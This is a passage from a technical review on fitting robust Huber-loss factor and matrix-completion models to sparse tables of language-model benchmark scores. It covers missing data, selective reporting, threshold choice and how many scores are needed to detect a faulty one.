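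There are good reasons to accept this risk. Least squares cannot distinguish a rare skill from a repeated fault either, and two false zeros for one model are enough to create a second factor. A factor that rests on five models also provides little information about the other 91. Most importantly, a robust fit leaves the unusual scores as large residuals, where an analyst can find them, while least squares may absorb them into a factor. Centofanti and colleagues plot the standardised residuals as a coloured map and mark those beyond 2.57, which makes it easy to see whether the unusual scores form a block or stand alone.

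People who use a capability index usually see the factor scores and not the residuals, so they could easily miss a real skill that appears only in the residuals. The choice of models also affects which contrasts are visible. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a test of multistep reasoning in a selected group of 188 models, but 0.50 among all 4,576. They attribute the reversal to model size. A fit to the full leaderboard might treat the smaller group's contrast as noise, even if it reflects a real trade-off.

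It seems best to use the robust fit for the general factor and to compare it with a least-squares fit before ruling out other factors. If a second factor appears only under least squares, the scores that the robust fit downweighted are worth checking. Rerunning those tests with different software would distinguish many testing faults from real skills, which changing the loss function cannot do.

### What the simulations leave out

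The Huber studies never use a table with only ten or twelve benchmarks. The single-matrix designs have at least 100 columns, and the smallest designs with several conditions have 20 rows and 20 columns per table. Centofanti and colleagues also use at least 20 columns.

All the true factors in the Huber studies are about equally strong. In the 100 × 100 designs with normal data, each has a singular value of about 100 error standard deviations, ten times the level at which a factor becomes detectable. In a 96 × 12 table, a second factor that explains 8% of the variance left by the first has a singular value only 1.7 times that level. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether the Huber loss preserves or removes a minor skill.

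No study simulates bounded scores or the way the bounds skew large errors. A more realistic simulation could start from the factors fitted to an actual leaderboard, draw each score using the number of questions in its benchmark, and replace 1% of the scores with zeros. The analyst would then know the true ranking and number of factors.

The two main Huber studies also don't remove any cells from their simulated data. Centofanti and colleagues remove a random 20% of cells, but 77% of the scores in the BenchPress table are missing, and developers are unlikely to choose at random which scores to publish.

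## Robust fitting when most scores are missing

The Huber algorithms described so far assume a full table, but the BenchPress table has scores in only 23.3% of its cells and the Epoch data in about 19%. Iterative Huber regression could handle the gaps, because each regression can use whatever scores exist. Huber PCA would need to compare root-mean-square residuals instead of the lengths of residual vectors, because a model with 40 scores has a longer residual vector than one with 15. The Huber versions of the two fits proposed below are inferences.

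### Which scores are missing

Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few prominent models, read their release documents, and added every competitor mentioned in them, so models that developers often use for comparison ended up with many scores. The raw collection had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled, and they kept the better-covered part for the final table. Even in the final table, popular models have many more scores on popular benchmarks than on others, and newer and older models often have results on different benchmarks.

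Uneven coverage makes a regression less precise but need not bias it. Suppose a new benchmark has scores only for strong models. If the factor model is right, those scores still show how steeply results rise with capability (the loading), though over a narrower range. Halving the spread in capability doubles the standard error of the loading. A sigmoid is also harder to fit when all the scores lie near one end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models score well on those benchmarks yet.

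Selective reporting is a bigger problem. A robust loss cannot correct the upward bias it causes, because the published scores may look ordinary. Ho and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with capabilities estimated from benchmarks they don't report. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (average p-value 0.22). With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

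### Matrix completion with the Huber loss

Matrix completion means estimating a low-rank table from some of its cells. Wang and Fan (2022), in *Robust Matrix Completion with Heavy-tailed Noise*, do this with a Huber loss over the set $\Omega$ of observed cells:

$$\frac{1}{2p}\sum_{(t,i)\in\Omega}H_\tau\!\left(y_{it}-l_i^\top f_t\right)+\frac18\left\lVert F^\top F-L^\top L\right\rVert_F^2,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a cell has a score. The second term keeps $F$ and $L$ on the same scale. The algorithm has four steps.

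1. Replace every score beyond $\tau$ by $\tau$ with the same sign, put zeros in the empty cells, and divide the whole table by $p$.
2. Take the $r$ largest singular values of this table with their vectors, and split each singular value evenly between $F$ and $L$ to get starting values.
3. Move $F$ and $L$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For $F$, the step is
$$F\leftarrow F+\eta\left[\tfrac{1}{2p}\Psi L-\tfrac12F\left(F^\top F-L^\top L\right)\right],$$
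where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Psi$ holds the capped residuals, with zeros in the empty cells. The step for $L$ has the same form.
4. Repeat step 3 until the fit settles.

Let $m$ be the number of observed scores and $D$ the larger of $N$ and $T$. Wang and Fan prove that, with high probability, the root-mean-square error of the estimated common components is of order $\sigma\sqrt{rD/m}$. The errors must be independent with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$, but they may be skewed. No method can achieve a better rate, even with normal errors. The theorem also applies to the values the algorithm computes, whereas the Huber theorems for full tables describe an exact minimiser that an algorithm may not find. With the unknown constant set to 1, the expression is $0.32\sigma$ for two factors in the BenchPress table and $0.37\sigma$ for one factor in the Epoch data.

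However, neither dataset meets the conditions. The theorem requires $m$ to exceed a large constant times $D\log^2D$. Even without the constant, $D\log^2D$ is 3,181 for BenchPress, which has 2,604 scores, and 4,817 for the Epoch data, which have 1,324.

The theorem also assumes that every cell has the same chance of being observed, and step 1 relies directly on this assumption. Suppose one block with a tenth of the cells is 80% full and the rest of the table is 17% full, for an overall rate of 23.3%. Dividing by 0.233 makes the starting values average 3.4 times their correct size in the block and 27% too small elsewhere. Later steps can correct this if the start is close enough to the solution, but the proof no longer guarantees that closeness.

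Wang and Fan's simulations used 1,000 × 1,000 tables with five factors and a random 30% of the cells observed. With normal errors, the Huber loss made almost no difference. The simulations also used t errors with 2.1 degrees of freedom and a very skewed distribution, in which one error in 10,000 is 100 standard deviations and the rest are tiny. With these two distributions, the error of least squares was up to almost ten times that of the Huber fit at the highest noise level. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the Huber loss, because it uses the best threshold for each noise level, which an analyst would not know.

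The results depend heavily on the threshold. The theoretical threshold is $\tau=C\,(a+\sigma\sqrt{k})$, where $a$ is the largest common component in absolute value, $k$ is the average number of scores per row, and $C$ is a constant. Wang and Fan use $C=3$ in most experiments, but the best value in their threshold test was about 0.15. For standardised scores with $a=3$, $\sigma=0.5$ and BenchPress's 31 scores per model, $C=3$ gives a threshold of 17, which would almost never take effect, while $C=0.15$ gives 0.87. Very small thresholds also did badly in the simulations, partly because step 1 caps the scores themselves, which flattens the differences between strong and weak models. An analyst could use a large threshold for the starting values and a smaller one afterwards.

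### Uneven coverage and skewed errors

Liu and Weng (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Multiple Models in Matrix Completion*, study another Huber estimator, which penalises the sum of the fitted table's singular values instead of fixing the number of factors. They remove a factor of $\log(N+T)$, about 5.4 for BenchPress, from an earlier bound on the estimator's squared error. Wang and Fan's bound never had this factor. One of the two results also allows uneven coverage, which is more useful for benchmarks than removing the factor.

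| Result | Chance of observing a cell | Errors | Order of the root-mean-square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Fan | Equal | May be skewed | $\sigma\sqrt{rD/m}$ |
| Liu and Weng, uneven coverage | May vary within limits | Symmetric | $\mu\max(a,\sigma)\sqrt{rD/m}$ |
| Liu and Weng, skewed errors | Equal | May be skewed | $\max(a,\sigma)\sqrt{rD/m}$ |

The number $\mu$ measures how much less likely the rarest cells are to have a score than the average cell. If the least likely cell has a tenth of the average chance, $\mu$ is 10 and the bound is ten times as large as it would be if all cells were equally likely. The bound is useless when some cells have practically no chance of a score, and benchmark tables contain such cells because hardly anyone will run a withdrawn model on a test that came out later. The bound also requires the errors to average zero in every cell that has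 a score, which selective reporting would violate.

Benchmark tables have uneven coverage and probably have skewed errors, a combination that neither paper covers. Liu and Weng's results also require at least $160\min(N,T)\log^4(N+T)$ scores. For BenchPress this is about 11 million, a thousand times the number of cells in the table.

In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million synthetic tables. The tables had many patterns of missing cells, including some in which the chance that a cell was missing depended on its value, so they did not have to choose a single assumption about the gaps. They then tested MatrixFormer on an earlier BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, revealing up to 15 scores for each new model. Its root-mean-square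 error was 0.91 benchmark standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for a linear predictor based on correlations between benchmarks. On a complete table of MMLU subject scores, the linear predictor's error was slightly lower (0.27 against 0.29). They did not compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress method itself.

### Known errors, robust weights and empty cells

Hilder and colleagues designed their method for stellar spectra with missing values, outliers and unequal measurement errors. It divides each value's robust weight by the square of its measurement error. An empty cell gets zero weight, as if its measurement error were infinite. The algorithm computes these weights, runs a weighted regression for each row and then for each column, and repeats. It requires no estimate of the probability that a cell is observed. Hilder and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, but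 they do not bound the error of the estimates.

Hilder and colleagues tested their method on 8,000 artificial spectra with 1,200 wavelengths each and five true factors. They corrupted 40 spectra entirely, replaced 0.4% of all values with bad ones, and corrupted a few wavelengths in 30% of the spectra. Their method recovered all five factors. Ordinary PCA recovered only the first, and a robust PCA that didn't use measurement errors missed the factor for absorption lines. Both were at a disadvantage because Hilder and colleagues filled in their missing values with zeros, though most values were near 1. A weighted PCA that used the known measurement errors and skipped missing values was a fairer comparison. It found the smooth factors but also failed to isolate the absorption lines, so the robust weights seem to have helped.

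Unlike benchmark scores, these data had only about 5% of their cells missing, in blocks at random positions. Each spectrum had at least 1,000 values, while a BenchPress model has 31 scores on average.

The method also ran on 999,645 real spectra from the Gaia space telescope, taking nine minutes on one graphics processor and flagging 1,559 stars as unusual. This application showed that a robust score can favor too few factors. Hilder and colleagues scored each setting by how closely its held-out residuals, after robust weighting, resembled standard normal errors. A model with only two factors scored best because it treated most of the data as outliers, but its unweighted squared residuals were 12.7 times as large as the measurement errors implied. Hilder and colleagues instead chose 16 factors, which reduced the ratio to 1.10.

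The same problem could make a robust fit to benchmark scores seem to need only one factor. Checking the typical unweighted error on held-out scores would reveal this, because a fit that ignores half the scores predicts those scores badly.

### A Huber version of BenchPress

BenchPress alternates between small penalised regressions for the factor scores and the loadings. A Huber version would minimise

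$$\sum_{(t,i)\in\Omega}H_\tau\!\left(\frac{r_{it}-l_i^\top f_t}{s_{it}}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert F\rVert^2+\lVert L\rVert^2\right),$$

where $r_{it}$ is the transformed score after removing the model and benchmark means, and $s_{it}$ is the size of error that one would expect in that cell. With $u_{it}$ as the residual divided by $s_{it}$ and $w_{it}=\min(1,\tau/|u_{it}|)$, the update for a model becomes

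$$f_t=\Big(\sum_{i\in\Omega_t}\frac{w_{it}}{s_{it}^2}\,l_il_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in\Omega_t}\frac{w_{it}}{s_{it}^2}\,l_i\,r_{it}.$$

The update for a benchmark has the same form. The penalty stays quadratic. With $\tau$ and $s_{it}$ fixed, no step can increase the total objective.

Dividing each residual by the sampling error alone would overcorrect, because ordinary residuals also reflect differences in skill and test setup. On a 500-question test, these differences are much larger than the sampling error, so many sound scores would look like outliers. A better choice is $s_{it}^2=v_{it}+c^2$, where $v_{it}$ is the sampling variance and $c$ is the usual spread from all other causes. The table below shows the Huber weight of a 20-point residual at a predicted score of 50%, with $c=8$ points and $\tau=1.345$.

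| What the residual is divided by | 30 questions | 500 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 8 points for every test | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sampling error only | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Both combined | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The sampling variance should come from the predicted score, not the recorded one. Otherwise, a false zero would look like a very imprecise measurement on the logit scale and might never stand out as wrong.

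Weighted regressions alone would not make BenchPress robust to bad scores, because it subtracts each model's mean first. If one of a model's 15 scores is too low by five standard deviations, the mean is too low by a third of a standard deviation before the first regression. Using a Huber average or estimating the model's offset inside the weighted regression would limit this error.

Estimating each benchmark's scale also requires care when few scores are available. In one of the MatrixFormer tests, a benchmark had only two scores from which to compute a standard deviation, and a new model's score was 15 standard deviations above the mean. The linear predictor's error on that part of the data rose to 1.41, compared with 0.72 for MatrixFormer. The new score could still have been correct. Scores of 70% and 72% have a standard deviation of about one point, so an ordinary score of 86% would also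 be about 15 standard deviations above their mean. BenchPress requires at least eight scores per benchmark, which makes such extreme values less likely.

### A Huber version of the Epoch fit

Ho and colleagues fit their sigmoid with the `least_squares` function of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The function offers the squared loss and four robust losses: `huber`; `soft_l1`, a smooth version of the Huber loss; `cauchy`, the logarithmic loss that Hilder and colleagues use; and `arctan`, which levels off for large residuals. The `f_scale` setting serves as the threshold.

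Changing the `loss` setting to `huber` would also change the penalty. The function minimises a sum over a list of residuals, so a quadratic penalty of strength 0.1 has to be included as extra residuals $\sqrt{0.1}\,\theta_j$, one for each parameter $\theta_j$. SciPy applies the chosen loss to every residual in the list. With a threshold of 0.13, or 13 points of accuracy, the penalty would become linear for any parameter larger than about 0.4. A parameter of 2 would be pulled towards zero only about a fifth as strongly as before. The capability estimates could then change even if no score were wrong.

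SciPy also accepts a user-written loss function, which could apply the Huber loss to the first 1,324 entries (the scores) and keep the squared loss for the rest. Dividing the score residuals by their expected errors of about 0.1 would multiply their squares by 100, so the penalty strength would have to rise from 0.1 to about 10 to keep the same balance. The same caution applies to $\lambda$ in BenchPress.

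The Huber loss could substantially reduce the error that a false score causes in a single model's estimated capability. In the earlier example of a model with seven scores, all on tests where it should get 50%, a false zero lowered its estimated capability by 0.14 units, or about three months of frontier progress. With a threshold of 0.13 and the benchmark parameters held fixed, the drop is 0.04 units, or about one month, because the loss caps the false zero's influence relative to the other six scores.

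At the starting values that Ho and colleagues use, many valid scores would have large residuals, and the `cauchy` and `arctan` losses could give them almost no weight. Starting from the finished least-squares fit would be safer, perhaps with several other starts as a check.

### How many scores it takes to find a wrong one

No loss function can identify a wrong score if the model has too few other scores to constrain the fit. BenchPress fits three numbers per model, so apart from the effect of the penalty, it can match any three scores exactly, even wrong ones. A fourth score makes it possible to detect an error, but not to tell which score is wrong.

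Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 1, 1, −1 and −1 on one factor and 1, −1, 1 and −1 on the other. Least squares leaves residuals of −1, 1, 1 and −1 whether the first score is too low by 4 or the second is too high by 4. All four residuals have the same size, so the Huber loss gives every score the same weight and the fit is the same as with least squares.

If a model has $k$ unknown numbers, locating $q$ wrong scores takes at least $k+2q$ scores, even when all the others are perfect. Locating one wrong score therefore takes at least five scores in BenchPress and three in the Epoch fit, which has one capability per model. Ordinary errors in the other scores raise both minimums.

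The Epoch fit keeps only models with at least four scores, which seems to be enough, although scores near the ceiling add little information. If the slopes are equal, a score on a test where the model should get 99% gives less than 1/600 as much information about capability as a score near 50%. If two of a model's four scores are that close to the ceiling, its estimated capability depends almost entirely on the other two. When those two disagree, there is no way to tell from the model's own results which is right.

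Every model in the BenchPress table has at least 15 scores, so the problem mainly affects predictions for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from older models and a few of each new model's results. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this drop is an artifact of counting the known scores as errors of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors.

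The five-benchmark set that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend has just enough benchmarks to find one wrong score. Their low-cost set of ten includes two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and they say such repeats help average out noise. A near-duplicate test also provides a direct check on a suspicious result. Without one, rerunning the suspicious benchmark would help more than changing the loss.
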